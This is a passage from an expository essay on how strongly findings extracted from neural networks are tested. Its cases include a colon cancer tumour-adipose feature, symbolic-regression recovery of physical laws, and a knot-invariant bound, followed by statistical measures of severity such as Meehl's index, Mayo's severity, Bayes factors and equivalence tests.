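Strong responses alone don't show that a model is good. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* (March 2026) found images that strongly activated macaque neurons without using a model of the neuron. The researchers showed a batch of generated images, measured the firing, and used those measurements to choose the next batch. This method is useful for exploring which images a neuron responds to most strongly, but it doesn't predict a firing rate that the measurements could contradict.

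### A colon cancer feature that pathologists learned

A label matters more when people have to use the feature without the network. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on microscope slides from 3,652 Austrian patients to predict who would die of colorectal cancer. To find out what its risk scores depended on, they sorted small patches of the slides into 200 clusters, using the activations of a second network that measures how similar two images are. They then measured how much of each patient's tissue fell into each cluster.

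Together, the 200 clusters explained 73 to 80% of the variation in the risk scores, compared with 18% for nine standard clinical measures. The cluster most strongly linked to high risk showed clumps of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, so the team named it the tumour adipose feature. The amount of this feature alone predicted survival nearly as well as the whole network, with AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.68 in two groups of patients, compared with 0.70 and 0.69 for the network. The researchers took the feature from the internals of one network and selected it because it matched the output of another.

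Five people also judged whether each of 200 patches contained the feature, and they were right 87 to 95.5% of the time. The two pathologists among them were, if anything, slightly worse than most of the others.

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the feature predicted survival in 258 patients at an Italian hospital. Two pathologists studied examples of the feature, then scored the new slides through ordinary microscopes without knowing the patients' outcomes. The main analysis compared patients who had the feature in several places or throughout the tumour with everyone else, a cut-off the team chose in advance.

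After adjustment for cancer stage, the hazard ratio was 1.55 (95% interval 1.07 to 2.25), meaning that at any given time, surviving patients with the feature were dying at about 1.55 times the rate of those without it. For deaths from the cancer itself, the ratio was 1.86, but there were only 36 such deaths and the interval ran from 0.95 to 3.62.

The researchers formally predicted only the direction of the effect, and they were right. But to decide how many patients they needed, they also assumed a hazard ratio of 2.5, based on earlier data. That is outside the interval for deaths from any cause. It would be unfair to call this a failed prediction, since they used the figure only for planning and didn't say which kind of death it referred to. The earlier study had measured deaths from the cancer, and for those the interval includes 2.5. Still, we should expect some shrinkage, because researchers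 picked this feature for standing out among 200. If the true ratio for all deaths is 1.55, a study with this many deaths had only about a two-in-three chance of a significant result.

The team also planned a comparison by the amount of the feature, after seeing pilot data from 200 cases.

| Amount of the feature | Patients | Hazard ratio, death from any cause | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 1 (comparison group) | |
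| In one place | 26 | 0.91 | 0.46 to 1.78 |
| In several places | 31 | 1.00 | 0.55 to 1.84 |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 | 1.23 to 2.85 |

L'Imperio and colleagues describe this association as depending on quantity. The estimates look more like a threshold, with no extra risk until the feature is widespread, although the two middle groups are too small to rule out a gradual rise. If there is a threshold, the main analysis set the cut-off too low and made the difference look smaller by counting patients with the feature in several places as positive. The pathologists were also fairly consistent in judging whether the feature was widespread, agreeing in 90% of cases, compared with 72% for the exact category.

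Other evidence supports the association itself. Pathologists had independently described a very similar sign, in which tumour cells touch fat cells directly, and *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker in colorectal cancer* linked it to the network's finding. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (February 2026) studied more than 4,000 patients from four cohorts and found that tumours in contact with fat were more common among those whom deep-learning models rated as high risk. The association is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one hospital's slides.

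The size and cause of the effect are less settled. A meta-analysis from July 2026, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA) predicts adverse outcome in colorectal cancer*, found only retrospective studies, which differed in their patients and in what they adjusted for. Researchers could now test the ratio of 1.87 for widespread contact with fat in a prospective study. They could use the same scoring rules, state a range around that figure before following any patients, and check whether the ratio stays near 1.87 or shrinks again.

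## How can a network's internals yield an equation or a bound?

A hazard ratio of 1.87 describes one comparison between two groups of patients. An equation gives a value for every combination of its inputs, and a bound sets a limit that no case may exceed, so both can rule out many more possible results. Physicists have obtained equations by fitting short formulas to the numbers that one part of a network passes to another. Mathematicians have obtained a bound by finding which inputs a network was most sensitive to, then working out the relation themselves.

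### Symbolic regression

*Symbolic regression* is a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. The computer looks for both the form of the equation and its constants, whereas in ordinary regression a researcher chooses the form, such as a straight line, and the computer finds only the constants. A typical program builds many random formulas from the input variables, constants and operations such as addition and division. It keeps the ones that fit best, then alters and recombines them over many rounds.

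A good fit isn't enough to choose a formula. Suppose a quantity has the values 144, 36, 16 and 9 at distances r = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The formula 144/r² fits perfectly with one constant. So does a cubic polynomial with four constants, because four constants are enough to fit any four values. But at a distance of 5, the first formula predicts 5.76 and the cubic predicts −60.

Programs therefore penalise complexity. One common rule is to take the best formula at each level of complexity and pick the one that reduces the error most for the complexity it adds. *Introduction to Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (2025) lists several problems with the method, including noisy data, the vast number of possible formulas and the difficulty of defining simplicity objectively. Because simplicity is hard to define objectively, the winning formula depends partly on the choice of penalty.

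The large number of possible formulas is also why researchers train a network first. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a result that depends on two unknown functions, one applied to the output of the other. If each function has a billion candidates, a direct search would have to consider 10¹⁸ pairs. If a network has already learned the two functions as separate parts, a program can fit a formula to each part in turn and consider only two billion candidates.

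### Forces inside a graph network

Cranmer and colleagues used *graph networks*, which treat objects as points and the relations between them as links. For bodies that attract or repel each other, the network works as follows:

1. For each pair of bodies, one small network uses their properties and positions to compute a *message*, which is a list of numbers.
2. The graph network adds up all the messages that arrive at a body.
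3. Another small network uses this sum and the body's own properties to predict its acceleration.

Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since a body's acceleration depends on the sum of the forces on it. But the training rewards only accurate accelerations, so the messages don't have to be forces. When each message had 100 numbers, a linear fit to the true forces explained at most 3.6% of the variation in the messages in any of eight simulations.

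The team then cut each message to two or three numbers, matching the dimensions of the simulated space, and the fit explained at least 94.7% of the variation in all eight simulations. A penalty that pushed most of the 100 numbers to zero worked about as well in six simulations but failed in the two with electric charges. Small messages help because the network has to recover the total force from their sum. With no spare numbers, it can do this only if each message is the force itself, apart from a change of axes and units.

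Symbolic regression on one of these messages gave

message ≈ (0.021 Δx m₂ − 0.077 Δy m₂) / r³

where Δx and Δy are the distances between the bodies along two axes, m₂ is a mass and r is the total distance. Dividing a displacement by r³ gives a force that weakens with the square of the distance, so this is the inverse-square law along a tilted axis. The constants 0.021 and 0.077 mean little by themselves, because messages have no physical units until someone calibrates them.

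The team recovered many of the force laws this way, though some attempts failed. These were all rediscoveries of laws that the researchers had written into the simulations, and they show that the method can find a law when one exists.

### A new formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also applied the method to a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos. The team wanted to predict the overdensity at each of 215,854 halos in a simulated universe from its properties and those of its neighbours. Overdensity is how far the density of matter at the halo exceeds the average.

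After training, the messages seemed to contain only one informative number. Symbolic regression on the two parts of the network gave

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

Here δᵢ is the overdensity at halo i, Mᵢ is its mass, rᵢⱼ is its distance from a neighbour j, and the Cs are constants fitted to the data. Each neighbour's contribution depends on its mass and distance, and closer neighbours contribute more. The formula then adjusts the total for the halo's own mass.

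| Formula | Information it uses | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Same value for every halo | None | 0.421 |
| Designed by hand | The halo's mass and the total mass within 20 distance units | 0.121 |
| New, without masses | Speeds and distances | 0.120 |
| New, with masses | Masses and distances | 0.0882 |

The new formula's error is 27% lower than that of the formula designed by hand, but the comparison is slightly unfair to the older formula. The older formula has three constants and ignores everything beyond a sharp cut-off, while the new one has seven and lets a neighbour's influence fade gradually. Seven constants are unlikely to overfit so many halos, but a physicist who had allowed for a gradual decline might have done equally well without a network.

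In a more impressive test, the team removed the 20% of halos with an overdensity above 1, trained another network on the rest, and got a formula of the same form. The network's average error rose from 0.0634 on the training halos to 0.142 on the denser ones, while the formula's rose only from 0.0811 to 0.0892. The formula fitted the training data less closely than the network did but was much more accurate on the denser halos. *VERaiPHY* (2026), an overview of machine learning in physics, describes a closed formula as an extremely compact representation and notes that such formulas often extrapolate successfully.

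The form of the equation implies that two halos of equal mass, with neighbours of the same masses at the same distances, must have the same overdensity, whether the neighbours lie on one side or all around. With its constants fixed, the equation also predicts a specific overdensity for each halo. If researchers refit all seven constants for every new dataset, it rules out much less. So far the equation is a claim about a simulated universe. A stricter test would apply it with unchanged constants to a different simulation or to real galaxies.

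### Newton's law from the solar system

Some of the same researchers later moved from simulations to the solar system. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of positions for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) and kept another three years for checking. The positions came from a NASA database, which calculates them from a gravitational model fitted to observations. The data were therefore cleaner than raw telescope measurements and already reflected the law the team hoped to recover.

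In place of known masses, the network had one adjustable number for each body, and it divided the body's total message by that number to get an acceleration. This built in Newton's second law, that acceleration is force divided by mass. The researchers also built in the third law by making the messages between two bodies equal and opposite. The network still had to learn how the force depends on the masses and the distance.

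Symbolic regression tested more than 100 million formulas against 500 examples of the learned force. The best-scoring one was

F = −G M₁M₂ r / r³

where the r above the line is the displacement between the bodies, with a direction, and the r below it is the distance. This is Newton's law of gravitation. The program also found a value for the constant G close to the true one.

The network's first estimates of the masses were off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the learned force with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. The remaining errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect anything else in the data. Venus, for example, has no moons, and its orbit would be nearly the same if it were twice as heavy. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted from the true orbits after several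 months.

Lemos and colleagues say that this was a rediscovery and that it depended on the laws and symmetries they supplied. They recommend treating formulas from such a search as candidates for further experiments.

Newton's law makes definite predictions far beyond these data. Doubling the distance must cut the force to a quarter, whether the bodies are a planet and its moon or two galaxies. The network is accurate only for inputs like those used in training. But a formula can also be wrong where nobody has checked it. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicts, a discrepancy that general relativity explains. Over 30 years this is only about 13 arcseconds, far too small to notice in a network whose accelerations were off by around 0.2%. The search found the simplest law that was good enough at that level of accuracy, and that law is only approximately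 true.

### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with a network that had no physics built in. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the next position in new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation.

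To find out whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers did the following:

1. They gave the network further training, this time to predict the strength of the force on a planet. The examples came from about 9,000 simulated systems.
2. They had it predict forces in 1,000 other systems, at moments that closely resembled ones in the training examples.
3. They used symbolic regression to look for a formula that gave the predicted forces from the true masses and distances.
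4. They repeated the search on five different samples of the predictions.

The five searches gave five different laws, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The simulated planets orbited at 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, so distance alone should change the force by a factor of nearly 20,000, but cos(cos(x)) never changes by more than a factor of two.

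As a control, the team ran the same search on predictions from a very simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. The search found Newton's law in all five samples, so its earlier failure was due to the transformer's predictions. Symbolic regression always returns its best formula, even when the numbers follow no sensible law, so getting an equation isn't evidence that the network contains one.

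The test was harder than it sounds, though, because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, and a light planet's path depends very little on its mass, as Lemos and colleagues found with Venus. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including the correct force at two moments from each test system in the extra training. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, which visibly move each other. The resulting law, with force proportional to m₁/eʳ, was still wrong, so missing information about mass probably doesn't explain the whole failure.

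The experiment also didn't examine activations. The formulas came from the network's outputs after further training, whereas Cranmer's and Lemos's teams fitted formulas to an internal part of the network. Vafa and colleagues chose to use outputs because what someone finds inside a network may not show how it will behave on a new task. But their experiment doesn't rule out that something resembling the law exists inside the network.

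Kepler, too, could predict planets' positions without a theory of force, by using ellipses. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a reply to Vafa and colleagues, suggests that transformers can learn either kind of model. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which the transformer at first treated as unrelated symbols, even when they were neighbours. The reply identifies three simple assumptions that correct such problems, including smoothness in space and a focus on the recent past. The transformer learned a model based on the shape of the whole orbit, like Kepler's, when it could use a long stretch of earlier positions, and one based on local forces, like Newton's, when it could use only a short stretch.

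Even a network that has learned something true about orbits may yield a different law from the one a researcher expected. For example, the elliptical shape of a planet's orbit doesn't determine how strongly the Sun pulls on the planet.

*Discovery of Interpretable Physical Laws in Materials via Language-Model-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses a language model's scientific knowledge to guide a search for formulas directly in data about materials. This may well find good equations, but they come from the data and the literature, not from the internals of a network trained on the materials.

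### A bound on knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots with *invariants*, quantities that don't change when someone bends the loop without cutting it. One is the *signature*, a whole number that comes from algebra. Others describe the geometry of the space around the knot, which for most knots is a curved geometry called hyperbolic. Before 2021, mathematicians knew of no connection between the signature and this geometry.

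Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, describe how a team from DeepMind and two universities found one:

1. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of new knots, compared with a baseline of 25%, and never wrong by more than 2.
2. They scored each measurement by gradient attribution, the method that the Alzheimer's team applied to features.
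3. Three numbers stood out. All of them describe a tube-shaped surface around the knot: its length λ in the direction of the knot, and the two parts of a complex number μ that describes a path once around the tube. A new network that used only these three did about as well as the original.
4. The mathematicians combined the three into a single quantity, the *natural slope*, defined as the real part of λ/μ. A simple linear model that used only the slope was also right for 78% of knots.

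The scores in step 2 measure the network's sensitivity to its inputs, so this case also uses no features from hidden layers. People used the scores to see which measurements mattered, then found the formula themselves.

They then conjectured that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

where σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. In words, the gap between the slope and twice the signature is always less than a fixed multiple of the volume plus a fixed amount.

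Several large datasets supported this conjecture. The team then generated about 36,000 knots from special braids to look for counterexamples, and found some. A companion paper by Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, explains why the conjecture fails. Adding q full twists to three strands of a suitable knot makes the slope roughly −9q and twice the signature roughly −8q. The gap between them grows with every twist, but the volume stays below a fixed limit, so enough twists will break the inequality however large c₁ and c₂ are.

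| Knot | Slope | Twice the signature | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| (−2, 3, 7) pretzel knot | −18.2 | −16 | 2.2 |
| 12a52 | −18.6 | −16 | 2.6 |
| A suitable knot with 100 added twists | About −900 | About −800 | About 100 |

The corrected inequality, which the mathematicians proved, is

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

The new quantity, inj, is the *injectivity radius*, which measures how narrow the space around the knot is at its narrowest point, excluding the region closest to the knot. The limit on the gap is now a constant times the volume, divided by the cube of this radius. Adding twists makes the radius very small, which raises the limit enough that the twisted knots no longer violate it.

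The proof covers every hyperbolic knot, which removes the suspicion that would otherwise fall on a theory loosened exactly where it had failed. The companion paper also proves a version without the injectivity radius. After the slope is corrected for certain short loops in the space around the knot, the remaining gap is at most a fixed multiple of the volume.

### How much did the network contribute?

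In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) argues that the network's part in the knot result was small. With about 200,000 parameters and 2.7 million examples, it helped pick out three relevant numbers from about a dozen. He thinks conventional statistics would probably have done this too. The network didn't supply the slope, the inequality, the counterexamples or the proof.

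The companion paper gives this view some support. It says the team noticed the relation through machine learning, but also that early scatter plots of pairs of invariants had shown a strong and surprising correlation between the signature and the real part of μ. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes another case in which logistic regression was enough. Researchers used it on a problem about a family of symmetries in physics, examined which inputs mattered, and arrived at a new conjecture that mathematicians later proved. The survey also reports that a later team used the same cycle of prediction and attribution to obtain a quantitative result about affine Deligne–Lusztig varieties.

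The knot result was testable because it was an inequality claimed to hold for every knot. Whether a network or a scatter plot suggested the three numbers makes little difference to that.

### Why a bound risks more than a correlation

The twisted knots refuted the original inequality, but they are hardly evidence against the weaker claim that slope and signature are correlated. Within that family, the slope stays close to 9/8 of twice the signature, so the two are almost perfectly correlated. A correlation describes the overall pattern in a particular sample, and a few thousand odd cases among millions barely change it. A universal inequality also covers all the knots that nobody has sampled, which is the kind of generality Popper valued. Anyone looking for a counterexample can choose the strangest knots available.

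However, both inequalities require only that suitable constants exist, so no finite list of knots could refute either of them, because someone could always choose larger constants. The mathematicians refuted the original only by finding an infinite family of knots in which the gap outgrows every choice. To make the corrected bound easier to test, the team conjectured that c = 0.3 is always enough, which a single knot could refute. The largest ratio in their data required c to be at least 0.234.

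The same applies outside mathematics. Suppose the researcher in the invented leaf-network example claimed that no tree with more than 300 pores per square millimetre survives a severe drought. One surviving tree with 320 pores per square millimetre would refute the claim, if the count was right and the drought was severe enough. That tree would barely change the correlation between pore density and death. If the researcher claimed only that some limit exists, a defender could raise the limit each time a tree above it survived.

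The knot researchers also made a riskier conjecture that the signature and the real part of μ always have the same sign when the signature is large compared with the square root of the volume. They then disproved it by twisting two groups of strands in opposite directions, which made the slope about 4q and the signature about −2q. They replaced it with the conjecture that the probability of matching signs approaches 1 as random knots get more complicated. This may well be true, but it rules out much less, because any particular knot can be an exception.

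Davies and colleagues' other result, in representation theory, led to a conjecture with no constants to adjust. Mathematicians assign polynomials to pairs of permutations (ways of ordering a list), and the question is whether a pair's polynomial can be calculated from just a large diagram of the permutations between the two. Some diagrams have 362,880 points, and Davis accepts that ordinary statistics wouldn't have worked here. Attribution showed that certain links in the diagrams mattered unexpectedly often, which led the mathematicians to a way of splitting each diagram in two. They proved that at least one such split always gives the right polynomial, and conjectured that every split does. The team checked this on about three million diagrams for lists of up to seven items and more than 130,000 larger ones. A single wrong coefficient would have refuted the conjecture, and they found none.

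## How narrow must a prediction be for the test to be severe?

The conjecture about permutations needed no tolerance, because each coefficient of a polynomial is either right or wrong. Measurements of blood or leaves contain errors, so a prediction about them must allow a range of results. How wide that range can be depends on how many results seemed possible beforehand and how precise the study's measurements can be.

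### Meehl's index

In Meehl's 1990 example, a meteorologist who correctly predicts that it will rain some time next April impresses nobody. Correctly naming the five days on which it rains is better, and getting the millimetres of rain right for each day would make other scientists take the theory very seriously. Even if everyone knew that April would have exactly five rainy days, the meteorologist would still have to pick the right set of days from 142,506 possibilities.

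Nalborczyk explains in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* how Meehl turned this idea into a number. The *tolerance* is the width of the range the prediction allows. The *plausible range* (Meehl calls it the *Spielraum*) covers the results that people thought possible before considering the theory. Its limits can come from the definition of a scale, physical facts or background knowledge. For IQ, Meehl suggests 55 to 145, so a prediction of "111 to 114" has a tolerance of 3 in a plausible range of 90.

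The index multiplies two quantities:

closeness = 1 − miss / plausible range

intolerance = 1 − tolerance / plausible range

index = closeness × intolerance

The miss is the distance from the observed result to the nearest edge of the predicted range, or zero if the result is inside it. Meehl averages the index over many experiments to describe a theory's track record.

*Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a reader's summary of Meehl's 1990 paper of the same name, compares two theories about a quantity that can lie between −1 and 1. One predicts a value above 0, the other a value between 0.1 and 0.3, and the observed value is 0.4. The vague prediction is correct and scores 0.50, while the precise one is wrong but scores about 0.86 (0.95 for closeness × 0.90 for narrowness). Meehl wanted this result. A narrow prediction that just misses can be better evidence for a theory than a vague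 one that succeeds, because a theory with no truth in it would rarely come so close with such a narrow prediction.

### Scoring a predicted AUROC

The next table applies the index to a classifier's AUROC, using two different plausible ranges.

| Prediction | Observed AUROC | Index if 0 to 1 is plausible | Index if 0.5 to 0.9 is plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than chance | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0 |
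| 0.74 to 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 0.74 to 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 0.74 to 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.32 |

In the last row, the classifier was no better than a coin toss, yet the failed prediction scores 0.70 on the wider range. The miss is 0.24, so closeness is 0.76, and the tolerance of 0.08 makes intolerance 0.92. The AUROC would have to fall to about 0.28 before this prediction scored less than a correct prediction of "better than chance".

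A plausible range of 0.5 to 0.9 is more sensible, because few people would expect a medical classifier to be worse than chance or nearly perfect. This range lowers the bad miss's score to 0.32. But "better than chance" now rules out nothing in the range, so it scores 0 even when it is right and still ranks below the bad miss.

Simulations in Hogarty's (2000) *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences* showed the same weakness. A prediction's precision affected the index far more than its accuracy did. An uncontrolled confounder also biased the index in an unpredictable direction.

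Witte, Stanciu and Zenker (2022), in *Predicted as observed?*, report that several critics found the index too complicated, and suggest dividing the predicted difference by the observed one. A ratio of 1 means perfect agreement. This measure is simpler and needs no plausible range, but it works only for point predictions and does not account for how risky the prediction was. It also becomes erratic when the observed difference is close to zero, which is often when a prediction has failed. It seems better to report Meehl's two quantities separately. With the narrower plausible range, the bad miss then has an intolerance of 0.80 and a closeness of 0.40, which shows readers that the prediction was risky but wrong.

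### Calculating severity

Meehl deliberately left sampling error out of the index, so a result from 25 people scores the same as one from 25,000. Mayo's severity calculation depends heavily on sampling error.

In the Alzheimer's study, the fragment-length classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 on 25 new people. Suppose someone claims that its true AUROC, the value it would have in an unlimited number of similar people, exceeds 0.70. The severity of the test is the probability of observing 0.78 or less if the true value were only 0.70:

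severity = P(observed ≤ 0.78 if true value = 0.70) = Φ((0.78 − 0.70) / SE)

SE is the standard error, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard errors. A standard error of 0.094 gives a z of 0.85 and a severity of about 0.80, while a standard error of 0.02 gives a z of 4 and a severity of almost 1.

| Claim about the true AUROC | Severity with SE 0.094 | Severity with SE 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
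| Above 0.60 | 0.97 | More than 0.999 |
| Above 0.65 | 0.92 | More than 0.999 |
| Above 0.70 | 0.80 | More than 0.999 |
| Above 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Above 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

*Severe Testing* calls a severity of 0.80 poor evidence, because it corresponds to an error probability of 0.20. If the true AUROC were 0.70, a study like this one would still produce an AUROC of 0.78 or higher about one time in five. The last row shows that greater precision can also lower severity. If a very precise study observes 0.78, the true value is unlikely to be above 0.80.

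### How many people it takes

The biostatistician James Hanley and the physician Barbara McNeil devised an approximation for the standard error of an AUROC. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of patients with acute lung failure, writes it out:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Here A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of patients and n₀ the number of controls. Q₁ is A/(2 − A) and Q₂ is 2A²/(1 + A). For A = 0.78:

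1. A² is 0.608, Q₁ is 0.639 and Q₂ is 0.684.
2. With 13 patients and 12 controls, the top line is 0.172 + 12 × 0.031 + 11 × 0.075, or about 1.37.
3. Dividing by 13 × 12 = 156 gives 0.0088, and the square root is 0.094.

So the first standard error in the table matches a sample of 25 people, split as evenly as possible between two groups. By the same formula, the second, 0.02, requires about 265 people in each group. That makes 530 altogether, or roughly 21 times as many people for an error about a fifth as large.

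Strictly, the severity calculation should use the standard error for a true AUROC of 0.70. For 25 people this is 0.106, which lowers the severity from 0.80 to 0.78. The approximation seems good enough here. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the approximation with a method that uses all the individual scores, and found close agreement across 40 datasets. The two largest disagreements came from the datasets with the fewest positive cases, 8 and 16, so some caution is reasonable for 12 or 13 patients. Goodfire's published interval of 0.56 to 0.95 implies a standard error of about 0.10, close to what the approximation gives.

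For a given number of patients, an uneven split between the two groups makes the AUROC estimate less precise. In the lung study, the expected AUROC was 0.75, and only 41 of the 193 patients were expected to have the rapidly improving form of the illness. The standard error was therefore 0.047, whereas an even split would have given 0.035.

Estimating a high AUROC to a given precision takes fewer people than estimating a lower one. *Plasma cell-free DNA 5-hydroxymethylcytosine and whole-genome sequencing signatures for early detection*, a study of oesophageal cancer, calculated that estimating an AUROC of 0.934 to within 0.05 would take 67 people in each group. For an AUROC of 0.78, the study's formula gives about 194.

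### What a narrow claim can gain

van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, object that Mayo's calculation ignores how specific a claim is and what people would normally expect. They use Mayo's own example of a plant that discharges cooling water. The water is normally at 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 would be an emergency for the ecosystem. The average of 100 measurements is 152, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true temperature exceeds 153 has a severity of only 0.16, so the measurements don't support it. But the calculation would also give 0.16 if the normal temperature were 100 degrees, and then a reading of 152 would obviously call for action.

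This example doesn't show that the number is wrong. In either case, the measurements are poor evidence for a temperature above 153, and the decision to act also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The objection about specificity is stronger. In a large enough study, "the AUROC exceeds 0.51" can pass with a severity near 1, although it only requires performance barely better than chance.

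Van Dongen and colleagues prefer to measure evidence with a *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. In their invented example, veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder receive either psychotherapy alone or psychotherapy with the drug MDMA. Under a vague hypothesis, psychotherapy alone succeeds in less than half of cases and the combination in more than half. Under a specific one, the success rates are 20 to 30% and 70 to 80%. They compare each with a hypothesis under which every combination of success rates is equally probable. The table gives the Bayes factors when exactly a quarter of the first group and three quarters of the second recover.

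| Hypothesis | Share of combinations allowed | 4 people per treatment | 20 people per treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 25% | 2.64 | 3.89 |
| Specific | 1% | 4.37 | 16.53 |

The specific hypothesis gets more support from 8 people than the vague one gets from 40. More data would hardly help the vague hypothesis, because its Bayes factor can't exceed 4. The competing hypothesis gives a quarter of its probability to the combinations that the vague one allows, so it predicts any result at least a quarter as well as the vague one does. In general, the limit is 1 divided by the share of the plausible range that a claim allows, if everything in the range was equally likely beforehand.

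If AUROCs from 0.5 to 0.9 are plausible, a prediction of 0.74 to 0.82 covers a fifth of that range, so even a perfect study could favour it by a factor of at most 5. A researcher who wants a factor of 20 has to predict a range only about 0.02 wide. A narrow prediction also loses support more quickly when the results miss it. In the veterans example, the Bayes factor for the specific hypothesis falls towards zero once the recovery rates move away from the predicted ones.

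### Replacing the null hypothesis of zero

Researchers can make a test more demanding by replacing the null hypothesis of exactly zero effect with one that the effect is no larger than a stated minimum. This is called a *minimum-effect test*. *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a continuous index test*, a simulation study of diagnostic accuracy, uses such a null hypothesis for the AUROC. If the minimum is 0.70 and the significance level is 5%, a study of 25 people would need an observed AUROC of about 0.87 to pass. With 265 people in each group, 0.74 would be enough, so an observed AUROC of 0.78 would pass only in the larger study.

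An *equivalence test* asks whether the effect lies within a stated range. The null hypothesis is that it lies below the lower limit or above the upper one. Researchers test each limit separately at the 5% level and count the prediction as supported only if they can reject both possibilities. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval is inside the range. Medical researchers mostly use equivalence tests to show that two treatments differ by too little to matter, but the method also works for a range that doesn't include zero. With a standard error of 0.02, an observed AUROC of 0.78 has a 90% interval of 0.75 to 0.81, which fits inside a predicted range of 0.74 to 0.82. With 25 people, the same AUROC has an interval of about 0.63 to 0.93, which doesn't fit.

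*Confirming the Null* (2024) connects equivalence tests with Mayo's work and argues that a theory that passes an equivalence test has passed a severe test if the margin is strict enough. The paper also accepts that someone can always construct another theory that makes the same prediction for this experiment but different predictions for others. An equivalence test can therefore support a predicted range, but not one particular explanation of it.

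### The good-enough principle

Serlin and Lapsley (1985), in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, propose a similar rule in reply to Meehl. They accept that no theory is exactly true, in physics or in psychology. A physicist who predicts a value of 2 will always find a discrepancy if the instruments are precise enough. Scientists should therefore decide in advance on a margin, Δ, within which a result is good enough, so that the physicist predicts 2 ± Δ. A psychologist who predicts that a treatment will raise test scores has to say by how much, and a tiny rise no longer counts as a success.

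Serlin and Lapsley also say the null hypothesis should be that the theory is not good enough. They follow the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who advised researchers to choose as the null whichever hypothesis would be worse to reject wrongly, because a test directly controls the rate of that error. Serlin and Lapsley consider supporting a false theory the worse error.

In their example, a theory predicts an average of 10, give or take half a standard deviation. A sample of 32 observations has an average of 9.8 and a variance of 1.2, so the test statistic is 32 × (9.8 − 10)² / 1.2, or 1.07. If the true average were exactly half a standard deviation from 10, a statistic below 1.38 would occur only 5% of the time, so the researchers can conclude that the theory is good enough. With so few observations, even a perfect theory has only about a 75% chance of passing.

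The good-enough principle only partly answers Meehl. Serlin and Lapsley point out that psychologists don't pick directions at random, and that if the true effect is smaller than Δ, even a lucky guess about the direction will fail in a very precise study. The principle helps only if Δ is larger than most of the background correlations. Suppose these average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and Δ is 0.10. In a huge study, a worthless theory would pass about 2% of the time, instead of 50%. But if the background correlations are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the worthless theory still passes 40% of the time.

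### Choosing the smallest effect that matters

It is usually best to base a minimum on how the result will be used. A doctor may have no use for a blood test with an AUROC below 0.70, even if the AUROC is certain to be above 0.50. For a theory with no immediate use, Serlin and Lapsley suggest using the error of the best available measuring technique as the minimum. Background correlations in the field are another guide.

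Earlier studies can also help decide which effects are too small to count. *How intelligence interviewees mentally identify relevant information* looked for effects on what people choose to tell an interviewer. Related studies had found effects of 0.54 to 1.68 in log-odds, so the researchers treated anything between −0.25 and 0.25 as negligible. An increase in the odds therefore had to be at least 28% to count. A recommended rule would have set the limit near 0.1, or about 11%, but the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't run a study precise enough for that.

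A minimum based only on sample size is harder to defend. The simulation study of diagnostic accuracy worked backwards from each simulated sample to the minimum AUROC that the sample could exceed with 80% power. That makes sense for comparing statistical methods, but in a real study, a small sample could then change which hypothesis is tested.

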